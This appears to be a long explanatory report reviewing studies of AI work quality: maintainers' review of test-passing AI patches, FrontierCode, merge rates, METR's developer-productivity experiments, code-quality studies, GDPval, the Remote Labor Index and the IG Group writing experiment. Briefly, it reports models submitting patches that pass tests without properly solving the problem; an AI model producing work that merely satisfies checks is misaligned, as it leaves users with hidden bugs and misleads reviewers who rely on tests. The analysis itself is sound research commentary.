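So maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and 30 points if it were 81%. It would disappear only if maintainers normally accepted fewer than 40% of good human patches. The 68% may also be too high, because a maintainer might have recognised a patch that their project had merged. In that case, the real gap would be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

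Many of the rejected human patches were almost good enough to merge. Maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR repeated the analysis with that 80% threshold as the standard for a good patch, the models again scored about half as well as they did on the tests.

### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem or contained a bug that the tests had missed. Others fixed it but broke something else. The rest worked but were poor code, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Users may eventually run into the first two kinds of problem, whereas poor code mainly makes work harder for whoever has to change it next.

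The mix of failures varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were only about code quality, where 3.7 Sonnet's patches had failed the tests outright. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality.

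METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't satisfy maintainers. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers reviewed patches to old versions of their projects, where the usual automated checks no longer ran, so they had to take METR's word that the patches passed. However, METR made approval easier by telling maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally ask for.

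The problems were also small, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the 24-point gap was measured on models that are now more than a year old.

### FrontierCode and the models of 2026

The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how maintainers from 36 open-source projects listed what they would require before merging a solution to each of 150 tasks. A solution scores zero if it misses any requirement classed as a blocker. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the requirements it meets. Software checks most requirements by running tests or measuring how much code the patch touches, and a language model judges others,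 such as readability.

One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function, but when a warning had several lines, the model sent only the first through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so an ordinary test of it would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place, and the rest will still print in the old one. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker.

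In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 52% on all 150 tasks and 13% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, which suggests that the best models still often fell short of what maintainers would ask for. Because the tasks changed, comparing the June and October scores doesn't show how much the models improved.

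It is hard to say how far Claude Opus 5.5 falls short of the human level, because these are rubric scores rather than merge rates and Cognition gives no score for human patches. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, partly because checks found cases that the original had missed. Human code that maintainers accepted might therefore lose marks too. Claude Opus 5.5 would be at two thirds of the human level if human patches scored 68%, and at half if they scored 90%.

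### Merges that nobody else reviewed

METR's acceptance rate is informative because someone other than a patch's author decides whether to accept it, whereas authors on GitHub often make that decision themselves. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied the effects of a US export directive that, in June 2026, made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, another test-based benchmark. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who never used it.

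Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. These developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so the merge rate had little room to rise even if the better model improved their work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no recorded approval from anyone else. The typical pull request waited less than half an hour. A merge rate like this shows that people finish what they start, but it is very weak evidence of how good the code is.

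AI seems to have slowed code review among colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools earlier and later. Coding agents raised programmers' productivity by more than they raised the firms' software output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. One would expect this pattern if *c*, the cost of making an item, falls and *r*, the cost of reviewing it, does not.

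Some teams cope by reviewing less. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking developers' work. Faros AI compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. It found that when AI use was highest, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. The same paper reports that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026. Some projects, such as curl, now cap the number each person can have open, and others have turned pull requests off.

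Projects that skip reviews appear to choose which ones to skip. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), such projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Although users never run the tests, a weak test can let later mistakes through, and a project that reviews less code depends more on its tests.

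### Whether AI made developers faster

METR's merge study may help explain an older result that had surprised METR. Between February and June 2025, METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. With AI they took 19% longer, although they believed it had made them faster. The best models of the time could already pass the tests on 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. If many passing patches needed more work before a maintainer would accept them, that could explain some of the slowdown.

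METR began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Negative figures in the table mean that AI saved time.

| Developers | Tasks from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
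| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved time. But based on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase, because the experiment probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

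Some developers refused to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

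Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25 hours out of 100. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment covers the remaining seven and shows a saving of 10 hours out of 70, or 14%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer drops the tasks before they are assigned. Selection also made AI look worse with e-books, but that was because weaker authors took it up first, whereas here its keenest users stay out of the experiment.

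Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. A few said the quality of the finished work depended on whether they had used AI, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suit AI. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6.

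### What happens to the code later

Reviewers reject clumsy code because they expect it to slow later work, but few teams would know whether it does. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, and most of their organisations had no objective measure of productivity or quality.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file appeared, and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that never added one.

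In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That gain had disappeared after two months, but warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, stayed 30% higher, and its measure of how hard the code is to follow stayed 42% higher.

Those percentages describe whole projects, which had also grown, and more code brings more warnings whoever writes it. After He and colleagues adjusted for project size and pace of work, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% is the better estimate of how much more complicated the AI-assisted code was.

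The study's data also suggest that complexity slows later work, but not enough to explain why the early gain vanished. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the gain. They think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. The data can't settle this, because a settings file shows only that somebody tried the tool. Cursor's agent was also new at the time, and the models it used were much weaker than today's.

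SonarQube's complexity score is at best an indirect sign of whether people will struggle with code. A more direct test is to give the code to someone new and time them. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, did this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly gave each of 75 new participants one of the modified applications and asked them to extend it without AI.

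The newcomers took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the previous developer had used AI. This is mildly reassuring, but the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase but had only 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that scored the code, although the completion times don't depend on that tool.

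The two studies are compatible. Borg and colleagues looked at one feature in one application, where a 9% rise in complexity would be hard to notice. The study by He and colleagues followed whole projects for months, while small differences built up. Borg's experiment also took place in late 2024 and early 2025, when assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions and a person put the code together.

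Two companies with products to sell have published more alarming figures. GitClear, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, reported in 2025 that copied code had grown from 8.3% of changed lines in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. AI may not have caused the increase, and a study by He and colleagues found no significant rise in duplication among Cursor's adopters. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reported later in 2025 that it had found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-assisted pull requests as in human ones. The AI-assisted pull requests may also have come from different people or involved different tasks.

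Independent results vary with the tool and with what the researchers measure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects later reversed 14.5% of pull requests by the coding agent Devin, compared with 11.5% of human ones, but code from all agents taken together was less likely than human code to show signs of a security weakness. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks. The main influences on quality included developers' expertise, how well they specified the task, and how well they wrote the prompt.

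### If AI also does the maintenance

All of this assumes that a person will have to read the code later. If AI agents make the later changes, it may not matter whether people find the code pleasant to work with. Hardly anyone reads the machine code that compilers produce, so nobody complains about its style. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for letting agents take over reviewing, because they could review a contribution at once where people might take weeks, and could explain a change more fully than a busy senior engineer would. Projects would then merge code based on test results, security scans and an agent's approval.

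This answers only some of the objections from METR's maintainers. If people no longer read the code, complaints about style and length matter much less. But maintainers also rejected patches that passed the tests yet didn't solve the problem or broke something else. An agent reviewing those patches would need to catch the problems that the tests missed.

It is also unclear whether agents cope well with code that people find messy. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents as they repeatedly extend their own code. It measures how much of the code is duplicated or unnecessary (verbosity) and how much a program's decisions pile up in functions that were already complicated (erosion). Agents tend to add new logic to existing functions instead of writing separate ones, so erosion increases as they go.

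Erosion matters to an agent only if it makes the agent's next change take more work or more likely to fail. In the warnings task, an agent that later had to redirect the warnings would need to find every line where Claude Opus 4.8's code printed one directly. It might well do that faster than a person, or it might change only the function, see the tests pass and stop.

Maintainers could also discard bad code and have AI rebuild the program. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, shows that AI can rebuild entire programs without seeing the original source code. If rebuilding becomes cheap and reliable, messy code would be less of a burden. But the agent in that benchmark has an existing program to imitate. In ordinary maintenance the program is supposed to change, and someone has to know which of its current behaviours users depend on.

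A version of Borg and colleagues' experiment that used agents in the second phase would test the argument fairly directly. Researchers would randomly assign agents a tidy or messy version of the same working program and ask for a long series of changes. If the agents did equally well with both, maintainers could worry less about style wherever agents do the upkeep. Projects whose maintainers have to vouch for the code themselves would still need code that people can read.

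## Blind grading of AI work by professionals

Most professional work has no automated tests and no maintainer who will have to work with the result. A budget or care plan is good if professionals who prepare such documents would use it. Researchers can find out through blind grading, in which these professionals judge the work without knowing whether a person or an AI did it.

The main example is GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, which also supplied the review times for the model of makers and reviewers. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and each turned some of their own work into a task. Each task includes a written request, any files needed, and a finished deliverable such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, and the results come from a public subset of 220.

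### How a model gets its score

A grader from the relevant occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The headline score is the win-or-tie rate:

(wins + ties) / comparisons.

Because a tie counts as a success, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%. If graders declared a tie in 10% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, the model would score 45% + 10% = 55%.

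Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, at 47.6%, just short of parity. It was strongest in layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A competitor's model came first in OpenAI's own test, which is some reassurance that the company didn't design the test to favor its own products.

An expert who reviews GPT-5's drafts and redoes the bad ones works 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone, but the figure differs for other models. The table gives this relative speed for each model, first with a single draft and then with as many drafts as it takes to get a good one.

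| Model | Win rate | One draft | Repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A figure below 1 means that the expert took longer with the model than without it. Getting and reviewing a draft from GPT-5 takes about 113 minutes, nearly all of it review, and a good draft saves the 404 minutes the task would have taken. Asking for a draft therefore saves time on average only if more than 113/404, or 28%, of drafts are good enough. GPT-4o's share was far below 28% and o4-mini's was barely above it. A model with a win rate of 80% would make the expert 2.1 times as fast with one draft and 2.8 times as fast with repeated drafts.

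All these models date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over that period, and today's are much stronger, so the scores reflect AI performance as of 2025.

### How often the experts agreed

The 71% agreement between GDPval's experts is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A common correction is the statistic kappa:

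*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Leaving ties aside, GDPval's graders had a kappa of (0.71 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.42. Disagreements like these largely average out over 1,980 comparisons, but they matter more to an employer who asks one expert about one document.

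The grading was also only partly blind. Patwardhan's team removed models' names from the filenames but left the content unchanged, and some models had recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok's output occasionally included the model's name. A grader who noticed these habits could guess which deliverable came from an AI.

### Why the models lost

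The graders explained their choices in writing. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed all the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently left out files that their responses had promised, or didn't use the data they had received.

GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. When the researchers told it to turn each page into an image and inspect it before finishing, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. So some of the gap between GPT-5 and the professionals came from GPT-5 not checking its work, which better instructions could partly fix.

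Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. The researchers showed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts in the same occupations. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic. In another 23%, the experts disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version. The most common rating, making up the remaining 48% or so, was acceptable but weaker than the professional's work.

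If these proportions hold for all of GPT-5's losses, and everything that didn't lose was usable, then about 82% of its work was usable (39% + 0.71 × 61%). So the share of its work that was good is 39% if "good" means at least as good as a professional's, and about 82% if it means usable. An employer choosing between a professional and GPT-5 would care about the first figure, while one with nobody to do the job would care more about the second.

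### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a client would accept an AI's work on an entire project. Its 240 projects include animated videos, architectural plans, games and product designs, and came mostly from freelancers who had sold the work to clients through the platform Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, but a few very long ones raised the mean to 28.9 hours.

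An evaluator sees the client's brief, the freelancer's deliverable and the AI's. The AI succeeds if its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators vote on each project, and the share of successes is the automation rate.

The best of the six agents in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. The worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on about two, so the ranking is based on very few projects. Manus's successes were also mostly small jobs, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

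Evaluators rated 46% of the AI deliverables as poor in quality and 36% as incomplete, and found corrupted files in 18%. One agent produced eight seconds of video for a brief that asked for eight minutes. In some deliverables, a house changed appearance from one view to the next. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

Judging a project took 11 minutes on average, compared with almost two hours for a GDPval task. Similarly, curl's maintainers could reject an invented flaw quickly but needed hours for a plausible one. If agents' work gets closer to what clients want, evaluators will probably need longer to tell whether it succeeds.

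Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because they rejected almost everything. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Comparisons between two AI deliverables were more informative, and there evaluators agreed 57% of the time, against 33% expected by chance (kappa = 0.36). The team also rechecked every AI deliverable that evaluators had accepted, so the low automation rate probably includes few undeserved passes.

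As with GDPval, these are first results for agents that are now more than a year old. In 2025, newer models already generally came closer to completing the projects than older ones, so the 2.5% figure doesn't show what agents can do today.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

Both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so a difference in standards can't explain much of the gap. The Remote Labor Index also requires work that a client would accept, but by the estimate above, GPT-5's work on GDPval would meet that requirement about 82% of the time.

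The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval draws on jobs such as accountancy, law and administration, where much of the output is text, tables and slides. The Remote Labor Index has far more video, sound, 3D models and interactive graphics. In 2025, agents were poor at seeing what was wrong with such work and fixing it. For example, a model that can't detect that its floor plan contradicts the client's sketch is unlikely to correct it.

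GDPval tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, and models' win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. A longer project also has more parts that can be missing or inconsistent, and one missing part may be enough for a client to reject the whole project.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end software, which is one of the things AI does best. OpenAI excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people or using proprietary software. So neither percentage can be used to estimate how much paid work AI could do.

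### What an "AI" label does to a judgment

The Remote Labor Index wasn't blind, since evaluators knew which deliverable was the freelancer's. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment on how much it matters who people think made the work. The researchers showed 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. They told a random half that a marketing professional had written the slogans and told the other half that AI marketing software had.

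The slogans were identical, but people rated them as less creative and less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. The other group was told that a professional had written them, so the difference may come from people rating AI work lower and professional work higher because of the label. Either effect would distort a comparison between AI and professional work.

The label also affected people's effort. Participants could propose their own slogan, and 26% did. Those who thought they were reading AI slogans were 3.4 percentage points less likely to propose one, a relative drop of about 13%. They also found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. If reviewers react the same way, a label could make them read less carefully as well as mark more harshly. But the participants were members of the public doing a short survey task, and paid experts may be less affected.

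A grader's bias against AI work lowers the AI's win rate by the most percentage points when the two kinds of work are about equally good. Suppose the difference a grader perceives between two deliverables follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a label lowers the perceived quality of the AI's work by 0.2. A model that would win half of blind comparisons then wins only 42%. The same bias lowers a success rate of 3.9% to 2.5%.

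So the lack of blinding may have lowered the best agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index by a point or two, but it can't explain the 37-point gap between the two tests. Blinding will matter more as AI work approaches the professional standard.

### Trained writers and general readers

Graders also need to know what good work looks like, and in fiction they may disagree about it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) compared AI prose with excerpts by expert writers. The readers were 28 people trained in graduate creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated people without that training. For each pair of excerpts, they chose which was better written and which better matched the style of the author it was meant to imitate.

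In the first condition, the AI models got their guidance only from the request, with no extra training.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Strongly preferred the human text | Preferred the AI text |
| Match to the author's style | Strongly preferred the human text | No clear preference |
| Agreement on quality (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement on style (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.10 |

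The trained readers preferred human writing by about six to one on style and eight to one on quality. General readers preferred the AI excerpt on quality between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on the model.

The trained readers agreed about quality roughly as often as GDPval's professionals did, which suggests that they shared a standard. General readers hardly agreed at all, so one general reader's opinion of a passage barely helps predict the next reader's, even though the group leaned towards AI overall. That doesn't make general readers wrong, and a publisher who wants sales might sensibly follow their preferences, since most people who buy novels have no training in writing. But a test that used only one of these groups would have misrepresented how readers as a whole see AI prose.

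Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a model, training it further on books by the author it was to imitate. This time the trained readers reversed their verdict and preferred the AI's excerpts to the expert writers'. The features they objected to in the first condition therefore came from how the models wrote by default, and AI prose can avoid them.

It is harder to say exactly what the fine-tuning fixed. AI models have recognisable habits in fiction, as in business documents, and people who read prose for a living are likely to notice them. Some trained readers may have guessed which excerpts were AI-made in the first condition and marked them down for it. If so, the reversal came partly from better writing and partly because the fine-tuned excerpts were harder to identify as AI-made. The excerpts were also short, and writing a few hundred convincing words in an author's style is very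 different from sustaining a plot over a whole novel.

The popularity of books on Amazon shows what general readers like, but this experiment is a reason to doubt that trained readers would agree.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR, whose studies of programmers and code review appeared in the previous section, published more recent results in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR summarises progress on checkable tasks by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling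 roughly every 3.6 months.

METR also added tasks that software can't score. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff graded the designs. This was a demanding standard because the graders were also the intended users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful.

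The models had nevertheless improved. A year earlier their designs were "clearly below the bar", and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". A design can evidently clear this bar without being good enough for METR to adopt. It would help to know how often the same staff would adopt a colleague's proposal, since researchers presumably discard many of their own ideas too. Maintainers in METR's code study rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

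In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) included a dataset of conceptual arguments in its September pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. This kind of task tests the ability to judge work rather than produce it, so poor performance is a reason for caution about leaving AI to check work that has no definite answer.

METR's evaluations of individual models fit the same pattern. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model it had tested had solved. But on an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", which limits the claim to work with checkable answers.

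The size of the gap between the two kinds of ability is still uncertain. Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgment tasks, and that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, which may explain why those abilities have grown fastest. The results on test design suggest that the other abilities have kept improving too.

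### What a self-contained task leaves out

Before AI starts a GDPval task, an expert has already done part of the job by deciding what needs doing, gathering the files and writing a precise request. Another expert judges the result. The win rate therefore measures how well AI produces the work when experts direct and judge it.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context. A human professional would also do worse with a vague request, but at work they can usually ask someone what it means. The test left this out, as does the Remote Labor Index, which excludes projects that involve working with the client or in a team.

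Newer models still seem to have trouble with everyday assignments. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on tasks its own employees give them than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Faisal also describes a calculation that the author and investor Ramez Naam made from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that OpenAI's models complete real tasks about 16 minutes long 80% of the time, and that Google's do so for tasks about 9 minutes long. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly 11 and 5 hours, or 41 and 33 times higher.

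Missing context is one plausible reason for the difference, but people disagree about how to interpret it. Employees may also give AI awkward tasks they would rather not do themselves, or count an answer as a failure when it needs only a small correction.

Win rates also count every loss equally. If 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, about 1.8% of all its work contained a catastrophic error. Using the work without review would save about 400 minutes per task, but the average catastrophe would outweigh those savings if it did damage worth more than roughly 370 hours of work (400 minutes / 0.018). A badly formatted slide deck would never do that much damage, but a wrong diagnosis or a fraudulent filing easily could. Professionals also make catastrophic mistakes, and Patwardhan and colleagues didn't measure how often, so the calculation can't show whether GPT-5 or a professional is riskier.

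## Can AI let non-specialists match specialists? The IG Group experiment

In GDPval, experienced professionals wrote the requests and others judged the results. Some employers hope AI will reduce their need for such experience, for example by letting a software developer write marketing articles. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested this at IG Group, a UK-based trading firm that publishes investing articles on its website.

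The 78 participants all worked for IG. Twelve were web analysts, who write these articles as part of their job. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who knew roughly what the web analysts did but had not written such articles. The other 40 were technology specialists, mainly software developers and data scientists, with no background in marketing or writing.

The researchers randomly chose which participants could use IG's own AI tool. Everyone then planned an article, setting out its structure, keywords and main points, and wrote it. IG executives graded each plan and each article from 1 to 5. The researchers also interviewed participants before and after the writing.

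*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that the team designed the experiment in 2024 and judged the articles on clarity and competence, using a scoring chart from IG's head of research. Neither Rand's report nor Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), which gives the fullest set of scores, names the model behind the tool or mentions whether the graders knew who had used it.

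### The gap closed in planning but not in writing

| | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

AI almost eliminated the differences in planning. Without AI, the technology specialists scored 0.80 points lower than the web analysts, but with AI the gap was 0.07. Both groups of outsiders planned better with AI than web analysts did without it.

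In writing, the marketing specialists with AI came within 0.04 points of the web analysts with AI, but the technology specialists were 0.54 points behind. AI hardly changed the technology specialists' scores, which were 3.38 without it and 3.42 with it. (Harvard Business Review reverses these two scores, but the difference is negligible either way.) So AI did little or nothing to close their gap with the web analysts, and the gap widened if AI improved the web analysts' articles by more than 0.04 points.

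Across all participants, AI cut planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22. The technology specialists were about half the participants, so they probably saved a lot of time too, and the quality of their writing seems to have stayed about the same.

That could still be useful to a firm with no web analysts, but less so to one that has them. Going by the overall averages, a web analyst with AI can plan and write an article in about 45 minutes, so having a developer write the first version saves the analyst time only if fixing it takes less than that.

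### Pasting the draft or spoiling it

Vendraminelli and colleagues think AI's usefulness depends on "knowledge distance", how far a person's field is from the task. A user has to recognise what is good in a draft and improve the rest, which someone from a distant field can't do. Planning follows a template, so even an outsider can tell whether a suggested heading makes sense. But writing involves many small decisions about tone and emphasis that people learn from experience.

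The evidence for this comes mostly from the interviews and supports two accounts of what the technology specialists did. Harvard Business Review reports that many of them simply pasted the AI's suggestions into their articles. Iavor Bojinov, a co-author of the paper, told Charter, a publication about work, that people using AI in a field they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". On the first account, the technology specialists' articles were about as good as the AI's own drafts, and the other two groups improved on those drafts.

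*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes technology specialists who made the AI's drafts worse by editing them. They cut what they saw as marketing spin, removed calls to action (lines asking readers to do something, such as open an account), and made articles too short to rank well in search engines. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" If these edits were the main problem, the technology specialists would have scored higher than 3.42 by leaving the AI's drafts unchanged.

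Both things probably happened, to different people, but the published scores don't show which mattered more. It would help to grade the AI's drafts before anyone edited them, and to compare the scores of people who changed a lot with those of people who changed nothing.

A simpler explanation may also be that the tool was good at planning and only fair at writing. With AI, all three groups averaged between 4.05 and 4.18 for planning, as one would expect if the tool's plans were good enough to use unchanged. Judgment would then have mattered in writing because the drafts needed work, not because writing always requires more judgment than planning.

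### How much 78 people can show

Charter notes that the sample was very small. If half of each group had AI, the web analysts' average with AI comes from only six people. Suppose scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.6. The margin of error on the difference between the web analysts and the marketing specialists would then be about

1.96 × 0.6 × √(1/6 + 1/13) ≈ 0.58 points.

The observed difference was 0.04, so the marketing specialists could actually have been as far behind as the technology specialists appeared to be. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people from a nearby field match specialists. It is better evidence that the technology specialists did worse than the marketing specialists, because those two groups were larger. On the same assumptions, that difference is 0.50 points with a margin of 0.42.

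The researchers could assign AI at random, but not occupations. Besides their knowledge of marketing, the marketing and technology specialists may differ in how well they write, how much they enjoy it and how hard they tried. A direct test of the proposed mechanism would be to teach some technology specialists what makes a marketing article work before they write one. If a few hours of this training closed the gap, that would be strong evidence for the mechanism. Olga Pirog, who used to lead IG's work on AI, told Harvard Business Review that training should move towards teaching people to recognise good writing.

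The graders also shared the web analysts' idea of a good article. One technology specialist cut material because he preferred articles that are "clear and direct", and some of IG's customers may well agree with him. Counting how many people read each article or then opened an account would test this. But IG was going to publish the articles, so its standards are a reasonable measure of whether it could use them. It would also help to know how many of the technology specialists' articles IG would have published, since a score of 3.42 out of 5 might be good enough.

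The experiment covered one kind of article at one firm. Charter asks whether the results would be the same if engineers, product managers and marketers each built a software feature. Software might be easier for outsiders in one way, because they can see when a program crashes but may not notice when an article is dull.

### Consultants who followed AI to the wrong answer

Two experiments from 2023 had already examined how well people judge AI output. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the better known one, which involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The paper first circulated in September 2023, and the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4.

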